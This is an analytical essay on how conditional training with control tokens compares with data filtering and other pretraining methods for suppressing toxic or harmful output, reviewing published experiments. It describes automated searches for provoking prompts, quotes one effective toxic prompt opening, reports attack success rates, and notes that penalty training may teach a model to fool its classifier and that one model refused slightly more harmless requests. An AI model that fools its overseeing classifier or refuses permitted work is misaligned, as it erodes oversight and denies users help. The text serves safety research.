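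If the labeller never makes a mistake, $P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ is zero for every insult and one for everything else. Insults then have a target probability of exactly zero in every context, and the other continuations keep their relative proportions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley proposed the same target for a system that must never curse. Reinforcement learning with a finite reward and a KL penalty never has such a target.

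A network with a softmax still can't give insults zero probability, but it can keep getting closer to zero with more training, because nothing in the objective pushes that probability back up. In theory, this is an advantage of conditional training, but it depends on the labels being right and the model having learned them.

### What the labeller misses

Let $m$ be the share of insults that the labeller wrongly marks as good, and $f$ the share of polite text that it wrongly marks as bad. Bayes' rule then gives

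$$\text{odds of an insult after "good"} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

The table gives the chance of an insult under the "good" token for two miss rates, assuming that the labeller never rejects polite text ($f=0$) and misses the same share of insults in every context.

| Chance of an insult before conditioning | If the labeller misses 1% of insults | If it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
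| 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

Of a thousand continuations in the 99% context, 990 are insults and 10 are polite replies. The labeller wrongly marks about 10 of the insults as good, so about half of the text labelled "good" is insults.

This is the odds rule from reward training with a different multiplier. A miss rate of 1% reduces the odds as much as a reward gap of 4.6 times $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained distribution. To match the multiplier of $e^{-10}$ in the earlier reward training example, a labeller could miss only one insult in 22,000. Because both methods multiply the prior odds, both are weakest where the context makes the behaviour very likely. Conditional training has the better target only if the developer can get the labeller's miss rate low enough.

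Wrongly rejecting polite text does much less damage. If a stricter threshold makes the labeller reject half of all polite sentences but cuts its misses by a factor of ten, the multiplier still falls by a factor of five. This favours strict thresholds like the one for toxicity. But a lot of harmless text then carries the "bad" label, so the model may learn that "good" means something narrower than "polite".

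Real miss rates also vary between contexts. Some classifiers score each sentence without using the text before it, but "I expected nothing better from you" might be a compliment after a superb meal and an insult after a failed exam. Korbak and colleagues note that whether a line of code breaks the style guide can also depend on the lines before it.

Mistakes can also follow a pattern. Suppose that 1% of insults are sarcastic and the labeller misses all of these but no others. Its average miss rate is still 1%, but conditioning doesn't reduce the odds of sarcastic insults at all, because they were all labelled good in training. A reward based on the same labeller would miss the same insults, so this problem gives neither method an advantage.

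### Luck and scarce examples

Return-conditioned supervised learning, a method in reinforcement learning, is closely related to conditional training. A network trains on recorded episodes, such as a robot's attempts at a task, and learns to predict each action from the current state and the return, which is the total reward the episode earned. The operator then requests a high return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the network's ideal behaviour from Bayes' rule, as above, with the recorded actions reweighted by how likely they were to lead to the requested return.

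*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) identifies what the method needs in order to succeed, one requirement of which is that outcomes depend very little on chance. In one example, the recorded behaviour chooses a good action with probability $\varepsilon$ and a bad one otherwise. The good action succeeds with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the bad one with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the bad action succeeds only 1% of the time, but it is chosen 99% of the time, so it accounts for half of all successes. A network trained to imitate successful episodes therefore chooses the bad action half the time. A wrongly labelled insult is like a bad action that succeeds by chance, and the numbers nearly match the 99% row in the table.

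If outcomes involve no chance at all, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the ideal version of the method achieves the return it is asked for, provided that this return sometimes occurs in the data from every starting point. This matches the case of the perfect labeller. But a real network learns from limited data, and for that case they prove a second bound. The loss in return from imperfect learning is at most

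$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

$L$ is the network's average prediction error on the recorded data, and $H$ is the length of an episode. $C$ limits how much more often the conditioned behaviour visits any state than the recorded behaviour did. The important term is $\alpha$, the smallest chance, in any state, that the recorded behaviour goes on to achieve the requested return. The guarantee weakens in proportion as $\alpha$ shrinks. A network with a low average error can still be badly wrong in the few states where good outcomes are rare.

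In a language model, this becomes a problem of too little data. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 passages in which two people have been abusing each other for several pages. If 1% of them continue politely, the model gets 100 examples of what "good" means in this context. If 0.01% do, it gets one, and mistakes on that example barely affect the training loss. The model then has to generalise from other contexts. It may apply the rule, learned from a huge number of other sentences, that "good" text is polite, or it may continue the abuse because that is what nearly always comes next. Bayes' rule can't predict which it will do, because the rule describes a model that has already learned the distribution. Perfect labelling wouldn't solve this problem, because the polite continuations would still be rare.

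An automated search for prompts that provoked toxic text found that "Get your hands off me, you dirty" was among the most effective against the conditionally trained model of Korbak and colleagues. The control token labels the whole sentence, and few sentences that begin this way can have earned a "good" label, however they ended. The model therefore had almost no examples of how to continue such an opening without toxic text after a "good" token.

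Brandfonbrener and colleagues produced a similar failure with a simulated point moving on a plane. The recorded data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right, and the goal was in the centre. In the hardest version, the point gained reward inside the goal but was penalised in a ring around it. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring, so episodes with a positive return were very rare. The return-conditioned networks never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the data contained many useful returns and the same methods did well.

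Longer episodes can make good examples even scarcer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a task in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with their length, because the network learns only from totals for whole episodes. Suppose each sentence in some context has a nine in ten chance of being abusive, independently of the others. One sentence in ten would be polite, but only one ten-sentence reply in ten billion would be polite throughout. If the label covered the whole reply, the model would almost never see a good one. This may be partly why labelling each sentence worked better than labelling longer texts, although Korbak and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

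The theory is also relevant to the contrast hypothesis, which holds that a model learns the boundary better from labelled examples of both kinds. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared return-conditioned learning with a form of filtering that keeps the best episodes and imitates them. They derived similar bounds for the two methods, but filtering learns only from the episodes it keeps, while the conditional method learns from all of them. The conditional method should therefore do better when the bad episodes contain useful information about the task. It also has to learn a separate behaviour for each return, which may take a larger network and cancel some of the gain. On benchmark tasks, mostly simulated robots, return-conditioned methods did well on human demonstrations that were good but imperfect. But on most of the datasets, methods that estimate the long-run value of each action did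 better than both.

### Letting the model write its own examples

If good examples are scarce, the model can supply more. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, turned conditional training into a fine-tuning method that does this. They began with GPT-2 large and repeated a loop:

1. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts, and a classifier gives each one a reward.
2. The program sorts all the continuations by reward into five equal groups, each with its own control token.
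3. The model trains to predict the continuations in each group after that group's token, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2.
4. The model writes new continuations under the token for the best group, which join the pool for the next round.

Each round adds text generated with the best token, so good continuations should become more common. But the groups are relative, so the best fifth of a very toxic pool may still be toxic. A prompt that nearly always leads to toxic text will also contribute few examples to the best group.

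Quark's KL penalty also removes the target of zero. The penalty compares the model with the original at each token, in the direction that makes it very expensive to drop a token that the original might have used. With a weight of $\beta$ on the penalty, the best distribution for the next token is

$$\frac{q+\beta\,p_0}{1+\beta}$$

where $q$ is the distribution in the best group and $p_0$ is the original model's. If $\beta$ were 0.05, an insulting word that never appeared in the best group would still keep about a twentieth of its original probability.

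Quark reduced toxicity about as well as reinforcement learning, or slightly better. Lu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts, compared with 4.4% after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and 3.5% after Quark. On a separate set of creative writing prompts, the rates were 61% for GPT-2, 4.8% for reinforcement learning and 1.8% for Quark. The same classifier supplied the training rewards and these scores, so the models may partly have learned to score well on that classifier. When people compared pairs of continuations from the first set of prompts, they judged Quark's less toxic in 12% of pairs and reinforcement learning's less toxic in another 12%. On the creative writing prompts, the figures were 15% for Quark and 8% for reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues tested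 Quark only with its best token, so these results don't show how often it produces toxic text when the prefix is missing.

Another of their experiments allows a rough check of the odds rule. They trained models to write text with positive sentiment, then measured how often the models did so after neutral and negative prompts.

| Model | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts |
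|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 94.1% | 43.1% |
| Quark | 95.0% | 46.6% |

As the rule predicts, both training methods left far more negative text after negative prompts. But a single multiplier can't explain the results. After neutral prompts, Quark cut the odds of negative text by a factor of about 19. Fewer than 1 in 20,000 of GPT-2's continuations of the negative prompts were positive, so the same factor would have left under 0.1% positive, but with Quark 46.6% were. When the training was for negative text instead, the rule predicts that about 75% of continuations of positive prompts would stay positive, but only 27.5% did.

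This isn't a clean test, because averages over many prompts can hide large differences between them. Still, it suggests that real training can do much better in difficult contexts than the ideal formulas imply, probably because the model generalises from easier ones. The odds rule seems to predict where a method will be weakest better than it predicts how weak the method will be. The two methods' results were also too similar to give much reason to prefer either one here.

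### Many tags and a warning light

Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposed using many labels rather than two. A developer would train separate classifiers for deceit, power-seeking, criminality, anger, sexual content and other categories, and use them to mark matching passages in the pretraining data with opening and closing tags. An operator could then ban different tags for different purposes. A customer-service assistant could never generate the opening tag for an "angry" or "rude" passage, whatever the customer wrote, while a fiction-writing program could generate either. An operator could also make a tag less likely without banning it, or change the settings halfway through an answer.

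Dearnaley argues that training on a control prefix makes it easier to produce an honest model, because the developer's classifier only has to recognise deceit in text that people have already written. Those people can't adapt to the classifier, whereas a model trained against one may learn subtler deceit instead of honesty.

Dearnaley also suggests using the probability of a banned tag, read just before it is set to zero, as a "warning light". Before a sentence starts, the probability of the "bad" token is the model's estimate of the chance that the labeller would reject what comes next, which is close to the prior chance of unwanted text. If the reading is 99%, Bayes' rule implies that conditional training gives little protection in that context. He suggests flagging or ending a conversation when a customer-service assistant has a significant probability of opening an "angry" passage.

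The warning fails on the kinds of bad text that the labeller missed. If the labeller missed all sarcastic insults, for example, the model has learned to predict a "good" token before them, so the reading stays low. The format also determines how often the operator gets a reading. A token at the start of each sentence gives one reading per sentence, while Dearnaley's tags would give one at every token because they can open anywhere.

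More tags may also make the thin-data problem worse, because fewer passages satisfy every restriction at once. Dearnaley acknowledges a version of this problem, since he wants a model that always acts out of selfless concern for everyone and accepts that people hardly ever do so consistently. He argues that individual sentences showing such behaviour are common, for example when employees work in their company's interest, and that a model should be able to extrapolate from these to acting that way all the time. It might, but neither Bayes' rule nor the results on return-conditioned learning can guarantee that kind of generalisation.

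### Objections to the proposal

One reader of the essay objected that a model unable to produce "bad" text couldn't explain why something is bad or warn anyone about it. Mentioning words is different from using them, as when a newspaper quotes an insult without insulting anybody. Dearnaley replied that the tags should cover only active examples of a behaviour. If Alice accuses Bob of lying, an accurate report of her accusation should not carry the "deceit" tag, so a model that can't open that tag could still report it. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes labelling much harder. A classifier that scores isolated sentences often can't tell a quotation from an attack. Dearnaley expected models at the level of GPT-4 to manage such distinctions.

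Others worried about building a switch for bad behaviour into a model, since a bug or a leak of the model's weights could let somebody turn it on. Dearnaley agreed that releasing the weights of a model with a working "criminality" tag seemed unwise. He suggested training a second model to imitate the first with that tag permanently off, and releasing only the second. He would use this method for behaviours that should almost never appear, and keep the switch for those that some users legitimately need. For the worst behaviours, his proposal therefore ends in something close to unconditional suppression, with conditional training used to produce the second model's training examples.

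A developer could also run the classifier on the model's output and penalise what it catches. Dearnaley recommended combining this with training on tags, but using penalties carefully because they may teach the model to fool the classifier. Comparing the model's predicted tags with the classifier's labels could also reveal mistakes in either. He cited the 2023 experiments as evidence that labels during pretraining work better than correction afterwards.

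The proposal depends on the classifiers, and another reader asked how anyone could have labelled so much text before GPT-4. Another commenter answered that people could also supply labels. Dearnaley's essay had already estimated that even running GPT-4 over an entire training set would cost less than training a similar model on it. He also noted that somebody has to name every category in advance, that behaviours such as anger have no sharp boundary, and that each change to the tags may require another round of pretraining. He therefore recommended trying new tags in fine-tuning first. He expected the approach to work up to roughly human-level AI, but thought a much more capable system might invent kinds of bad behaviour that no tag covers.

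Dearnaley goes too far when he writes that, if the operator bans the right tags, the model will never simulate anyone it has learned to classify as someone who would do bad things. The model learned that classification from imperfect labels and, in some contexts, from very few examples. Users, unlike the people who wrote the training text, can adapt to the classifier by looking for contexts where the model learned the wrong boundary. Dearnaley does expect it to be hard to make the method withstand skilled attempts of this kind.

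## Which gives fewer bad outputs when the choice is made during pretraining?

Dearnaley built his proposal on the pretraining experiments of Korbak and colleagues, which compared conditional training with several kinds of unconditional suppression. They trained small models from scratch on the same text, each with a different method, and scored what the models wrote. Conditional training did best overall, but it lost on two important measures. Models trained with unlikelihood training were far less easily provoked into toxic language, and those trained on filtered data wrote the cleanest Python code.

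### Four rivals to the control token

Each model had 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The toxic language and personal information tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the code task used 1.5 million Python files. For each task, one model trained in the ordinary way as a baseline, and another used conditional training, with a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line of code. The other four methods used the same scores without adding these tokens.

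To filter the data, the developer averages the sentence scores in each document, discards the documents with the worst averages and trains normally on the rest. Less text remains, so the model has to train on it several times to reach 3.32 billion tokens.

Unlikelihood training keeps all the text. On good sentences it raises $\log p$ as usual, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. On bad sentences it raises this instead:

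$$\alpha \log(1-p)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the bad sentences count. If the model gives a token in a bad sentence a probability of 0.9, the penalty is $2.3\alpha$, but at a probability of 0.01 it is only $0.01\alpha$. The method therefore penalises the tokens with the highest probability most. It also penalises every token in a bad sentence, including harmless words such as "the" and "you". In the toxicity experiments, a sentence counted as bad if the classifier put its probability of being toxic above 0.00078, so the method probably penalised many harmless sentences too.

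Reward-weighted regression trains on everything but gives better sentences more weight. If $R$ is a sentence's reward, the developer multiplies its contribution to training by

$$e^{R/\beta}$$

For toxicity, $R$ was minus the classifier's probability and $\beta$ was 1. A clean sentence therefore had a weight of 1 and the most toxic sentence possible had a weight of 0.37, so the model still learned to imitate the worst insults in the data, but more slowly. Advantage-weighted regression uses $e^{(R-V)/\beta}$, where $V$ is the model's estimate of the reward from the text so far. A polite sentence then counts for more in an abusive conversation, where $V$ is lower, than in a friendly one.

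### Scores without an adversary

Korbak and colleagues first had each model generate text freely at a temperature of 0.7. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, about 13 times lower. These scores are averages of a classifier's probabilities, so 0.0011 could mean roughly one blatant insult in 900 samples or slight rudeness in all of them. The worst-scoring samples improved by about as much as the average, which suggests that conditional training reduced severe toxicity as well as mild toxicity.

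Filtering came second to conditional training on every task except Python style, where it scored best. The toxicity scores of both methods were still falling when training ended, so more data might have reduced them further. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but achieved little on personal information and code. The two reward-weighted methods barely improved on ordinary training, which is unsurprising if toxic sentences kept more than a third of their weight.

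To see what each method cost in general ability, the researchers fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks from a benchmark called GLUE. The average scores in Korbak and colleagues were:

| Pretraining method | After training against toxicity | After training against personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
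| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

An untrained network scored 53.4 on the same tasks, so reward weighting against toxicity had removed most of the benefit of pretraining. Conditional training barely reduced performance. Filtering did almost as well, and the difference in toxicity between the two is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

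Other measures of ability showed larger differences between the methods. On personal information and code, filtering moved the model's output distribution further from that of a much larger OpenAI model than any other method did. But on a test of whether the model could write working programs, filtering was the only method to match ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem, and conditional training fell behind. For code, the two measures therefore give conflicting evidence about whether filtering damaged the model. I would give more weight to the programming test, because a model can move further from another model's distribution without becoming less useful.

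These results fit the idea that conditional training works well because it keeps the ordinary pretraining objective. If so, we would expect it to cause little loss of ability and to improve steadily with more data, and both happened. But filtering also keeps that objective, and its scores also kept improving. The results are therefore better evidence about why unlikelihood and reward weighting struggled than about whether conditional training is better than filtering.

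### Prompts that try to provoke the model

Free writing is an easy test. To find harder prompts, Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, as an attacker. The search began with a pool of prompts and ran for ten rounds:

1. The target model answered each new prompt 512 times, and the average score of its answers measured how well the prompt worked.
2. A program drew four prompts from the pool, favouring the ones that worked best.
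3. InstructGPT saw these four as examples and wrote 20 more for the pool.

Averaged over the whole pool, conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust methods. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's scores were up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, even after the last round. But every method got worse as InstructGPT's search went on, and none had levelled off after ten rounds. The final scores therefore depend on the length of the search, and a longer one would probably have found prompts that drew worse outputs from every model.

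On toxicity, unlikelihood training won by a wide margin. The single most effective prompts that Korbak and colleagues list show how wide:

| Task | Ordinary | Conditional | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 | not listed |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 | not listed |

The ordinary model almost certainly gave a toxic reply when prompted with a string of obscenities. The worst prompt for the conditional model, which began by calling somebody stupid, produced an average toxicity score of 0.16. None of InstructGPT's prompts raised the unlikelihood model's score above 0.008. The unlikelihood model also did better on a fixed set of provocative prompts, so its advantage wasn't an accident of InstructGPT's search for prompts.

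The difference may arise partly because long abusive exchanges contain few "good" examples for a conditional model to learn from, whereas unlikelihood training uses every abusive sentence in them as an example of what to avoid in that context.

Some of the unlikelihood model's robustness may come from damage to its general language ability. It did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, and a model that is worse at English will also write fewer coherent insults. On personal information, where unlikelihood training did little harm to the model's abilities, it was the least robust method.

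The table also shows that, on personal information and Python style, the most effective prompts worked better on the conditional model than on the ordinary one, even though the conditional model's average over the pool was lower for personal information. The Python figures are hard to interpret because the scorer graded the prompt together with the answer, so a prompt full of style violations scores badly whatever the model writes next. The personal information figures cover only the answer. The worst prompts there were lists of e-mail addresses, which make another address the obvious continuation. They also gave the model a combination it had hardly ever seen in training, a "good" token followed by a row of addresses, because a single detected address was enough to label a sentence "bad". The model may have continued the list and ignored the token.

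In all these tests, the "good" token came before the attacker's text, and the "bad" token had a probability of zero throughout. The attacker couldn't remove the prefix or write a different one. Korbak and colleagues therefore measured the conditional models under the best conditions an operator could provide, and we can't infer from these results what those models would do without the prefix.

### Early labels against late ones

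Most developers pretrain first and deal with bad behaviour afterwards. To test this order, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models 50% or 90% of the way through the data and trained them on scored text for the remainder, using each of the five methods.

Starting late always gave worse results than starting at the beginning of pretraining. On personal information, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used from the beginning, 0.0018 with a late stage of 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 with the shortest late stage (lower is better). The paper's text gives the length of that shortest stage as 3.3 billion tokens and its graphs give 330 million, but only the second figure fits the total budget of 3.32 billion. The text also describes early training as two to three times as effective as the shortest late stage, although 0.0023 is only about 1.8 times 0.0013.

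The gap was larger when InstructGPT attacked the models. On personal information, the model trained with labels from early on took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a model trained with them only later reached after one.

Even the short late stage used 10% of the training budget, far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% used in the fine-tuning projects that Korbak and colleagues cite. But the experiment doesn't settle whether early labels beat the post-training that developers actually use. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it did worse than supervised fine-tuning and they left the results out of the paper. A modern laboratory would have far more experience with that method and a much larger model to apply it to.

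### Did filtering get a fair test?

The comparison between labels and removal is flawed because the control tokens marked single sentences, while the filter removed whole documents based on their average score. A document with one vicious sentence among 200 polite ones might pass the filter, and the model would then learn that sentence as ordinary text. Conditional training would put a "bad" token before it. Some of the advantage of conditional training could come from working sentence by sentence, which a filter could also do.

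Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents as ways to remove medical knowledge from models while leaving everything else intact. Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. For the largest models, token filtering had the same effect as cutting the computing power used to learn medicine by a factor of 7,000.

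Scale might improve filtering much less for insults than for medical knowledge. A model that has never read about a drug can't easily work out the dose, but it can form an insult from words it already knows, such as "you", "are" and "stupid". Still, since filtering medical knowledge works better in larger models, a result at 124 million parameters may not hold for a model a thousand times larger.

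Repeating training text could also have hurt the filtered models. On the forum where Korbak and colleagues summarised their work, a reader asked whether the filtered model had seen only 5% of the dataset, presumably about 20 times over. If the share was close to that, the loss of ability would partly reflect a lack of fresh text. A developer with more clean text than it can use would not have this problem.

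The scores also have a weakness, because the same classifier labelled the training data and graded the outputs. Any kind of insult it missed in the data, it would also miss in the outputs. The ranking of the methods may still hold, since they all used this classifier, but the figure of 0.0011 measures how often the model wrote text that the classifier counts as toxic, and the true rate could be higher. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had already taken a simple precaution against this by screening a model's outputs for toxicity with one classifier and grading the results with another. A developer could likewise use one classifier to label training data and another to grade outputs.

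### A second comparison, with and without the prefix

The same month, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA published *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), a comparison that removes some of these doubts. They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on two amounts of data. They filtered and labelled the text in the same 2,000-token samples, so neither method had finer resolution. When the filter removed a sample, they replaced it with a less toxic one, so the filtered models didn't have to repeat text.

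Their most successful labels were in plain English. A sample might begin with a sentence saying whether it was a toxic post. About 65% of the samples had no label. The researchers then gave each model around 100,000 prompts, sampled 25 short continuations per prompt and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

On average, filtering cut this share by 17% and labelling cut it by 61%, compared with ordinary training. The labelled models also matched the ordinary ones on five standard language tasks and were slightly better at recognising offensive text. But labelling's reduction depends almost entirely on starting the prompt with the "non-toxic" sentence. Without it, the reduction fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, which is less than filtering achieved.

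As the operator hypothesis predicts, labelling gives fewer bad outputs than removal when somebody reliably supplies the prefix, and more when nobody does. If the labels had mainly taught the model to tell polite text from toxic text, more of the benefit should have remained without them. The toxic text was still in the data, and 10% of the toxic samples were deliberately left unlabelled, so training still encouraged the model to produce some toxic text when no label was present.

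The comparison still wasn't quite even. The filter removed only samples with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, which made up 4% of the data, while the "non-toxic" label went only to samples below 0.1. A filter set at 0.1 would have discarded about 65% of the text. The mismatch is partly unfair to filtering, but it also points to a practical advantage of labels, which let a developer ask for very clean output without discarding most of the training data. Prabhumoye and colleagues also used the same commercial classifier for labelling and grading, so their figures, like the earlier ones, don't reveal the classifier's own errors.

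### Labels in larger models

Google used control tokens against toxicity in PaLM 2, a large model released in 2023. This was the follow-up by Anil and colleagues that labelled only a fraction of the data. According to *Dolma* (2024), which reviews how developers prepare their training text, Google's report didn't give enough detail to reproduce the method. The report named the classifier but omitted the threshold and the length of text that each score covered. PaLM 2 shows that a leading developer thought the technique worth using at scale, but it doesn't show whether a filter would have done better.

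More informative experiments came two years later. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and changed the data step by step. They first gave every text a harm score from 0 to 5. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
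| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus a harmfulness tag and a special search | about 8% |

All these models had gone through safety training after pretraining, and were then fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Before the fine-tuning, they all had success rates near zero. The table therefore shows how much protection was left after an unrelated change to the model.

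The most striking result for the choice between labels and removal is that a model trained on only the safest text complied with more harmful requests (43.8%) than one trained on the raw web (38.8%). Maini and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. This supports the contrast hypothesis. But their filter removed everything with even a slight trace of harm, so the result is weak evidence about moderate filters, such as the main one in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents.

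Most of the later improvement came from rewriting harmful text to explain its risks, adding refusals and adding moral lessons, which together lowered the rate from 43.8% to 20.0%. These methods don't use labels, and they are unconditional because they try to make the model behave well everywhere.

Last, the researchers added the harmfulness tag, a special token inserted at random in 5% of the token positions in unsafe text and never in safe text. Unlike a control prefix, the tag appears in the middle of the text and has no "good" counterpart. The operator also uses it differently, through a procedure called SafeBeam that develops several possible continuations at once. At each step, SafeBeam computes how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate, drops the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most fluent of the rest. This is much like Dearnaley's "warning light", except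 that the operator uses the tag's probability to choose between continuations.

SafeBeam compares candidates only with each other, so it keeps half of them even when all are harmful. Adding the tag and the search still cut the attack success rate from 20% to about 8%, but the experiments don't separate their effects. There is also no reported run with the tag but without the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so we can't tell how much labels alone would have lowered the rate for a model trained on the raw data.

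The experiments give clearer evidence on timing. When the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the success rate was about 30%. Korbak and colleagues had found the same advantage for early labels in models less than a tenth of the size. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the model with the early tag had also trained on the improved data, but both favor early labels.

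### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested when such changes should begin. The researchers again used models with 1.7 billion parameters and trained them on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe text only. The researchers added the rewritten text, refusals and tags immediately, after 20% of training, after 60% or never.

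With ordinary sampling, the model pretrained only on safe text throughout was again the least safe, and starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the best results. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best. A tag can only guide the search if the model reliably associates it with harmful text, and the model that started earliest had the most training on that association.

Internal measurements support the same conclusion. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless text using each model's internal state. It was most accurate on models that had seen the tag from the start. This is some of the best evidence for the contrast hypothesis, since it shows that labels made the boundary between harmful and harmless text clearer inside the model, as well as giving the operator a way to control its output.

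But the models with a clearer boundary were not the safest under ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag. Even with SafeBeam, the models that had started at 20% or 60% resisted an automated search for adversarial suffixes better than those that had started immediately, so the best schedule for ordinary harmful requests was not the best one under attack. The cause is hard to isolate because the start time also changed how much safety data each model saw in total, although more of this data did not consistently produce a safer model.

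None of the schedules seriously damaged general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%. The model that started immediately scored highest, but it also refused slightly more harmless requests under SafeBeam. This study strengthens the case against training only on the safest text. It is less useful as independent confirmation because it shares data, methods and several researchers with the earlier study.

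### Keeping the bad text without labelling it

If a model learns the boundary better from examples of both kinds, leaving toxic text in the data might be enough to get the benefit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They started with a large, cleaned collection of web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan posts from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of clean text the same.

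Li and colleagues argue that a network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so some concepts have to overlap. In a toy network, they found that a pattern with few training examples overlapped heavily with other patterns, and that the overlap shrank as they added examples. If toxicity is rare in the data, pushing the model away from it may also push the model away from unrelated concepts.

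They measured toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, using two sets of prompts. The last column shows the prediction error on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, then DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Toxicity scores as labels | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Plain-English labels | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
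| 10% toxic data | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, then DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 10% toxic data, then weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data, then strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Steering here means finding the directions in the model's internal state that correspond to toxicity and shifting the state away from them while the model writes.

Before any attempt to suppress toxicity, the model trained on filtered data was less toxic than the one trained on data that included 4chan posts. The order reversed once the researchers tried to suppress toxicity. DPO barely helped the filtered model, but it cut the other model's toxicity by almost half on one set of prompts and by more than two-thirds on the other. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and the benefit shrank above that share.

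*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found a related tradeoff, in which models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. A developer who plans to use the pretrained model directly would want the filter, but one who plans to train it further might do better without it. Nearly every commercial model goes through further training.

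The two kinds of label, which follow the NVIDIA group's method, had mixed results. They halved toxicity on ToxiGen, a set of statements about particular social groups. On RealToxicityPrompts they hardly changed it, and the plain-English labels did worse than DPO on clean data. This is hard to reconcile with the 61% reduction that the NVIDIA group reported on prompts from the same source. One group averaged the toxicity scores while the other counted prompts with at least one toxic result in 25, and the two groups trained on different data. Until someone explains the difference, the 61% looks more like the result of one particular setup than a general property of labelling.

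The study only partly supports the contrast hypothesis. Toxic examples made toxicity easier to control, which is half of what conditional training relies on. But the 4chan posts had no labels, and the methods that benefited from them were unconditional. A developer could accept the argument for keeping bad text in the data and still see no need for a control prefix.

Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting text. Its prediction error was 3.23 instead of 2.62, which means its typical probability for the correct next token fell by almost half. In a separate test with an automated attack, 38.5% of harmful prompts still succeeded against the steered model trained with toxic data, compared with 46% for the steered model trained with clean data. Without steering, about 80% succeeded against either model. All these models were trained on fewer than 26 billion tokens, so the best share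 of toxic text for a large commercial model could be very different.

### Labels and filters in 2026

Control strings have become more common in pretraining, but mostly to speed up learning rather than to reduce bad outputs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an openly released model, reports putting a short description before every training text, giving its type, language, subject area and source. The developers wanted the model to learn faster, since a description makes the text after it easier to predict. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with detailed descriptions needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Coarse descriptions made no noticeable difference.

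A "good" or "bad" label is about as coarse as a description can be, so it probably won't speed up training. But the finding does make labelling for safety easier to adopt, because a developer who already puts a description before every text could add a harm score to it with little extra work.

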